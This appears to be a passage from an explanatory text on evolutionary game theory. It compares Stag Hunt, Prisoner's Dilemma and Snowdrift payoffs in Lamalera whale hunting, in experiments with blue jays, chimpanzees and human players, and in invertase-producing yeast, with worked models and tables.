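We cannot tell from the returns of whaling and fishing alone that the hunters face a Stag Hunt, because the same returns could produce a free-rider problem under different rules for sharing the meat. A village that had already solved such a problem by tying meat to participation would look like one that had never had it. Alvard and Nolin's conclusion therefore applies to the hunt as Lamalera organises it, and does not explain how the rules arose or what it takes to enforce them.

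#### Kinship and the choice of a crew

Kin selection could also explain why people hunt together, and crews do contain many relatives. In *Kinship, lineage identity, and an evolutionary perspective on the structure of cooperative hunting groups*, Alvard (2002) identified the crews for all 853 hunts between early May and early August 1999 and compared the lineages and genetic relatedness of 189 hunters. Once he accounted for lineage, kinship explained little about who hunted with whom.

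That is what one would expect if men use lineage to solve the coordination problem. A village can divide into crews by lineage because everyone can agree who belongs to each one. It could not do so with the rule "hunt with your relatives", because two cousins have different sets of relatives. Like the rule that the uphill driver digs, lineage gives people a shared way to choose among arrangements that could all work.

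The crew records cannot rule out kin selection entirely. Lineage members are often relatives, so a man who follows the lineage rule may help his kin without considering how closely related they are. The records also show who joined each crew, but not how hard each man worked in the boat. An idle oarsman could still receive a share unless his companions noticed and acted.

#### Food or reputation

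Another objection is that men may hunt big game for attention. According to the show-off model, hunters cannot keep most of the meat, and their reward is the favour they gain from others. Alvard replies that hunters in Lamalera do own shares of what they catch, which suggests they hunt more to feed their families and less for show.

However, hunters may gain in both ways. *Good Lamalera Whale Hunters Accrue Reproductive Benefits* (2004) reports that hunters, especially harpooners, had more children than other men of the same age. Harpooners, unlike other crew members, also married and started having children earlier. This could be because a harpooner's skill attracts a wife, because harpooners earned more meat, or because men who were already healthy or well connected became harpooners.

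If harpooning brings such large rewards, the harpooner and an ordinary crewman may be playing different games. The harpooner might gain by going out even on days when the expected catch is poor, while the crewman would do better to fish. Researchers could test this by recording who turns up on days when a full crew is unlikely. If reputation is an important part of the reward, harpooners should still come to the beach after the other men have gone fishing.

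## Running experiments with controlled payoffs

The uncertainty about which game the Lamalera whale hunters play is typical of fieldwork. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that field researchers usually cannot confirm that an interaction has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide how much food or money follows each pair of choices, so they know which game they have set up and can see whether the players behave as theory predicts.

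### Blue jays and the temptation to defect

In 1995, Clements and Stephens tested captive blue jays in two repeated games. *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004) reports that the jays readily cooperated in a mutualistic game, where they had no temptation to cheat, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rats and pigeons also cooperated very little in similar experiments.

Stephens suspected that the animals cared too little about future meals. In other experiments, a delay of one second had reduced the value of food to an animal by as much as half. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of the 2002 experiment, T was 6 pellets, R was 4, P was 2 and S was 0. Suppose a jay's partner plays tit for tat. If the jay defects once and then cooperates again, it gets 6 pellets instead of 4 on the first play and none instead of 4 on the second. It gains 2 pellets now and loses 4 later,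 so defecting is worthwhile if the jay values food from the next play less than half as much as food from this one.

Stephens and colleagues therefore changed when the jays could eat. Each of eight jays played against a "stooge", a second jay that saw only one lit perch at a time and so had to make the choice the computer had selected. The first jay's food collected in a transparent box, which opened after every play in some treatments and only after every fourth play in others. The stooge either played tit for tat or always defected. Each of the eight jays went through all four combinations, making 1,000 free choices in each. Before each treatment, the researchers used other payoffs to get the jay cooperating, so that they could test whether cooperation would last.

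| | Food after every play | Food after every fourth play |
|---|---|---|
| **Stooge always defects** | Cooperation falls towards zero | Cooperation falls towards zero |
| **Stooge plays tit for tat** | Cooperation declines in five jays and lasts in three | Cooperation stays high |

Most of the jays kept cooperating only when their partner reciprocated and their meals were delayed. But after cooperating with a stooge that defected, they cooperated again about half the time, so they were not playing tit for tat themselves.

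The stooge got two pellets on every play, whatever the other jay did. So a jay that cooperated gave its partner no extra food, although Science News' *Trust That Bird* described the cooperative perch as giving the neighbour a larger meal. The results are good evidence that jays can respond to a partner that reciprocates, but they do not show that two jays would start reciprocating on their own. Stephens and colleagues doubted that the conditions they needed were common in nature.

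#### Three bins of food

Stevens and Stephens let both birds choose freely. Each jay controlled a sliding table with three bins of pellets. A jay that chose the cooperative perch gave its partner the pellets in bins 1 and 2 and got those in bin 3. A jay that chose the other perch got the pellets in bin 1, and the rest fell into a container that neither bird could reach.

With a₁, a₂ and a₃ pellets in the bins, the payoffs are

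R = a₁ + a₂ + a₃, S = a₃, T = 2a₁ + a₂ and P = a₁.

The researchers could therefore change the game by moving a few pellets. They tested four pairs of jays, which spent 23 hours a day in the apparatus and earned all their food there. Each test treatment lasted 1,700 trials, or about 11 days. Before each treatment, the pair played a "cooperate only" game until both birds cooperated in at least 75% of trials for three days in a row.

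| Treatment | Pellets in bins 1, 2 and 3 | R | S | T | P | Trials in which both cooperated, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | At least 75%, by design |
| Defect only | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| Opponent control | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 54% |

The "cooperate only" game has the payoffs of by-product mutualism in the strict sense. A jay gets 3 pellets by cooperating and none by defecting, whatever its partner does, so R exceeds T and S exceeds P. However, neither bird's choice feeds the other, so the by-product is missing. Adding one pellet to bin 2 would supply it, because a cooperator would still get its own 3 pellets but would also send its partner one that would otherwise go to waste. The high cooperation in this baseline mainly shows that the jays had learned which perch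 gave them food. The mutualistic game of 1995 is better evidence of how jays behave with a partner.

If each jay had picked perches at random, both would have cooperated in 25% of trials. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperated much less often than that, and no more often than in the "defect only" game, where two cooperators got no more food than two defectors. The extra pellet from mutual cooperation, which makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a dilemma, had no detectable effect on how often they cooperated.

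In "opponent control", only a jay's partner could feed it. The jay's own choice did not affect how much it ate, so the payoffs of a single play favoured neither perch. Stevens and Stephens suggest several reasons why the birds still cooperated so much. The jays had just spent days cooperating and had no immediate reason to stop. They also cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, so a jay that fed its partner was more likely to be fed in return. Finally, animals may particularly dislike getting nothing. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, jays still got one pellet when their partners defected, and they cooperated less.

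In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the jays also seemed to choose more by habit than by strategy. They mostly repeated their own last choice, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have copied its partner's. A jay that had just cooperated did so again 81% of the time if its partner had also cooperated, and 67% of the time if its partner had defected. A jay that had just defected switched to cooperation only 12% to 23% of the time, depending on what its partner had done.

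This apparatus could not have tested a Snowdrift game. In the formulas above, R − T and S − P both equal a₃ − a₁, so a jay gains or loses the same amount by cooperating whatever its partner does. In a Snowdrift game or a Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on what the partner does. To create either game, the researchers would have needed an apparatus whose output depended on the combination of both birds' choices, such as one that delivered food to both when either bird acted.

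### Chimpanzees and people

In 2016, Alejandro Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues tested pairs of captive chimpanzees in a Snowdrift game. The chimpanzees could pull in a weighted tray of food together, or one could do it alone, but if neither pulled in time, both lost the food. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees can coordinate in such a game. In 2017 they reported a second version with chimpanzees, bonobos and children. The partner that waited for the other to act got the better reward, but if both waited too long, both lost their rewards. All three groups coordinated.

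The simple Snowdrift model assumes that players choose without seeing each other, but these chimpanzees could watch their partners and wait. With the driving example's payoffs of 4 for getting home and 2 for the labour, partners choosing independently would fail in one meeting out of nine. The chimpanzees should fail less often, because the more patient one can still pull at the last moment if the other does not. A success rate close to 100% would therefore be compatible with a strong temptation to free-ride, so waiting time is a better measure. A chimpanzee that pulls promptly when alone but hesitates beside a partner that could pull instead is probably trying to leave the work to its partner. A third condition, with a partner present but unable to reach the rope, would show whether the partner's presence alone slows it down.

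Most experiments on human cooperation have used the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Why humans might help strangers*, a 2015 review, calls it a mistake to assume that all social dilemmas have this structure. In 2007, Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues found that people playing repeated Snowdrift games cooperated consistently more than people playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Women cooperated more than men in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the Snowdrift game.

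People cooperated more overall in the Snowdrift game, as theory predicts, but repeated play makes it harder to tell why. People who meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection in either game, and strategies resembling tit for tat did well in both. The extra cooperation could therefore come from the immediate benefit of working alone, from reciprocity being easier to sustain there, or from both.

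A cleaner comparison would use single encounters and change as little as possible between the games. For example, T could be 5 and R could be 4 in both. If P is 1 and S is 0, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and theory predicts that nobody should cooperate. Swapping P and S makes it a Snowdrift game, in which players should cooperate half the time. If people cooperated 30% of the time in the first game and 50% in the second, the second result alone would seem to fit the theory perfectly, but the first would show that people also had other reasons to cooperate.

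One such reason is that people may care what their partner gets. Suppose a player values each unit of the partner's money half as much as a unit of their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma just described, mutual cooperation is then worth 4 + 2 = 6 to that player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5. Cooperating alone is worth 2.5, and mutual defection is worth 1.5. This player does better by cooperating whatever the partner does, as in by-product mutualism, although the experimenter has set up a Prisoner's Dilemma. Experimenters control the money or food that players receive, but not how much players value it or how much they mind the effort.

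### Yeast that shares its sugar

Experiments with yeast avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can measure payoffs directly as growth. A 2009 study by Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden showed, as noted earlier, that producers and non-producers of the enzyme invertase coexist on sucrose, although producers keep only about 1% of the sugar they release.

The experimenters tried different starting mixtures of producers and non-producers. Non-producers increased when they were rare, and over a wide range of conditions so did producers. Mixtures that began with mostly producers therefore moved towards the same stable share of producers as those that began with mostly non-producers. This convergence is much stronger evidence of a Snowdrift game than finding both strains in a flask.

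#### Why 1% is enough

A simple model in the spirit of the one Gore and colleagues used shows how such a small private share can matter. Let x be the share of producers in the population and k the fraction of sugar that a producer keeps. A non-producer then gets (1 − k)x units of sugar, and a producer gets k more. Suppose that growth is the square root of the sugar a cell gets, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and that making the enzyme reduces growth by c. A producer's advantage is

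√[k + (1 − k)x] − √[(1 − k)x] − c.

If a producer keeps 1% of the sugar it makes (k = 1%), that sugar raises its payoff by 0.1 when it is surrounded by non-producers, because it would otherwise have none. Among other producers, the same sugar adds only 0.005, because every cell is already well fed. If making the enzyme reduces a cell's payoff by between 0.005 and 0.1, producers do better than non-producers when rare and worse when common, which makes this a Snowdrift game.

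| Cost of making the enzyme | Stable share of producers if each keeps 1% | Stable share of producers if each keeps 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

The top row is by-product mutualism and the bottom row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If growth were proportional to sugar, the producer's advantage would always be k − c, so there could be no Snowdrift game, as with the jays' sliding tables. Gore and colleagues also explained the coexistence by benefits that level off.

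The researchers changed the outcome by varying the supply of histidine and glucose. Their producers could not make histidine, an amino acid, so reducing its supply slowed their growth but not the other strain's, which in effect raised the cost of cooperating. Adding glucose, which feeds both strains, made the sugar a producer keeps for itself less valuable. In the model with a cost of 0.02, producers disappear once the medium supplies as much free sugar as a population with 6% producers would release, and the payoffs become those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

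Normal yeast cells also adjust how much invertase they make. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (Raj and Saini, 2024) describes how a little glucose or fructose raises the activity of the invertase gene to about eight times its basal level, while a lot of glucose suppresses it. *Games microbes play*, a 2010 conference talk on the yeast experiment, interpreted this suppression as a good strategy for a Snowdrift game, because the cells cooperate only when others are not already supplying enough sugar. A "producer" in these experiments can therefore cooperate but does not always do so.

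The talk also reported that spatial structure always helped cooperation in the yeast, unlike in Hauert and Doebeli's grid model of the Snowdrift game, where it often reduced cooperation. A likely reason is that sugar spreads gradually, so cells close to a producer, including its own offspring, get more than distant ones. On the grid, a cooperator gives every neighbour the full benefit.

### Payoffs that evolve during an experiment

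The researcher sets the payoffs in a yeast experiment only at the start. Over many generations, mutations can change the cost of making the enzyme or how much sugar a producer keeps. Body size similarly changes the payoffs in the lion-inspired model of Király and colleagues. They point out that if evolution changes only a hidden part of the payoffs, such as a cost, an observer might see the behaviour change without noticing that the game has changed too.

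Raj and Saini followed six mixed cultures of producers and non-producers on sucrose for 200 generations. Producers made up half of each culture at the start, about 30% after one day, and about 70% by the end. In similar cultures fed on simple sugars, where the enzyme gives no advantage, neither strain increased consistently, though producers increased slightly in two of the glucose cultures.

In all six sucrose cultures, the producers had gained extra copies of stretches of DNA containing genes for sugar transporters, which bring glucose and fructose into the cell. Three cultures had also duplicated the invertase gene. Raj and Saini concluded that the producers were probably keeping more of the sugar they released. In the square-root model, keeping more sugar would mean moving from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. At a cost of 0.01, doubling the private share from 1%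 to 2% changes the game from Snowdrift to by-product mutualism.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the genes and a mathematical model, not on measurements of how much sugar the evolved cells kept. Raj and Saini's control experiment also shows that the change need not be a defence against free-riders, since keeping more sugar may simply help cells live on sucrose. Producers that evolved alone on sucrose improved about as much as those that evolved with non-producers. After a day in an equal mix with the original non-producers, producers from either group made up about half the culture, compared with 30% before they had evolved.

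Free-riders do not always cause producers to cut back. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) found that yeast evolved to make extra invertase even under strong pressure from non-producers. Earlier studies had suggested that producers in this position would make less.

### When growth rates mislead

Corina Tarnita and Arne Traulsen object to how biologists have classified such experiments. In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, they argue that the standard equation of evolutionary game theory assumes that all types would grow equally fast if they did not interact. If one type would grow faster even without interacting, predictions based only on the payoffs from interaction can be wrong.

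Their main example starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let n₁ be the number of cooperators and n₂ the number of defectors, in suitable units. Each cooperator grows at the rate r₁ − 3n₁ − 5n₂ and each defector at the rate r₂ + n₁ − 4n₂, where r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when both types are very rare. The other coefficients measure how much each type helps or harms itself and the other. They are the payoffs T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5, which are in the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma.

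If r₂ is 1, a population of only defectors stops growing when n₂ reaches ¼. A rare cooperator in that population grows at the rate r₁ − 1.25. If r₁ is also 1, this rate is negative and cooperators die out, as expected in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if r₁ is 2, the rate is positive and cooperators spread. The population settles at about 38% cooperators, although the coefficients are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

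Tarnita and Traulsen think something similar happened with the yeast, because the producers had a head start on sucrose. Someone who started with ecological equations rather than the idea of a public good would have considered coexistence possible from the beginning. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's statement about the study, *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025), Traulsen said that "many past studies may have misinterpreted the role of cooperation".

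This is a serious problem for anyone who calls an interaction a Prisoner's Dilemma after measuring only how the types affect each other. It is less serious if R, S, T and P stand for total growth, including any advantage a type has on its own. When r₁ is 2, a rare cooperator among defectors grows at a rate of 0.75, while the defectors have stopped growing, so S exceeds P. Cooperators on their own stop growing when n₁ reaches two thirds, and a rare defector among them grows at a rate of 1.67, so T exceeds R. Measured by total growth, this is a Snowdrift game, and it has the outcome expected of one.

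Gore and colleagues' classification holds for the same reason, since they tested whether each strain could increase when rare. It is also debatable whether the producers' advantage lies outside the game. Raj and Saini found that the two strains grew equally well on glucose, fructose or a mixture of both, so the difference on sucrose comes from the enzyme. Researchers can count the sugar a producer keeps as part of its payoff for cooperating or as part of its natural growth rate, but not both.

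Total growth is still an imperfect measure of payoff, because it depends on how crowded the culture is as well as on the mixture of types. Measurements in a nearly empty flask may therefore lead to a different classification of the game than measurements in a full one. Tarnita and Traulsen also note that a stable mixture can arise between types that benefit each other, compete, or live at each other's expense. Coexistence is therefore consistent with a Snowdrift game but does not show that either type helps the other.

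### From laboratory payoffs to wild ones

None of these experiments can show that wild animals face the payoffs the researchers chose. Wild jays may seldom face a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the tested jays' failure to cooperate in one does not mean that wild jays fail to cooperate. Stephens told Science News that many supposed examples of cooperation in the wild turn out to be cases where nobody benefits unless all partners act together. These cases are closer to a Stag Hunt, which his experiments did not test.

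Laboratory conditions can also affect how an animal responds to its payoffs. Stevens and Stephens kept their jays at 80% of normal weight, and a hungry bird may have more reason than a well-fed one to prefer food now. If delayed rewards help jays cooperate in the wild, biologists should look for reciprocity more where several exchanges contribute to one later benefit, such as the survival of a brood, than where each exchange brings an immediate meal.

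Researchers have checked part of the laboratory yeast game against nature. Bozdag and Greig found no non-producers among 110 strains from natural habitats, but they did find three unusual strains in nectar, which is rich in sucrose. These strains had three extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Some of Raj and Saini's cultures had similarly duplicated the gene after 200 generations on sucrose. These findings suggest that sucrose supply affects invertase production in the wild, but they are not evidence that wild producers face free-riders. To find out, biologists would have to measure how densely yeast grows in its natural habitats and how much sugar passes between cells. If cells are usually too far apart for escaping sugar to reach other cells, a mutant that stopped making invertase would have no sugar to take from producers.
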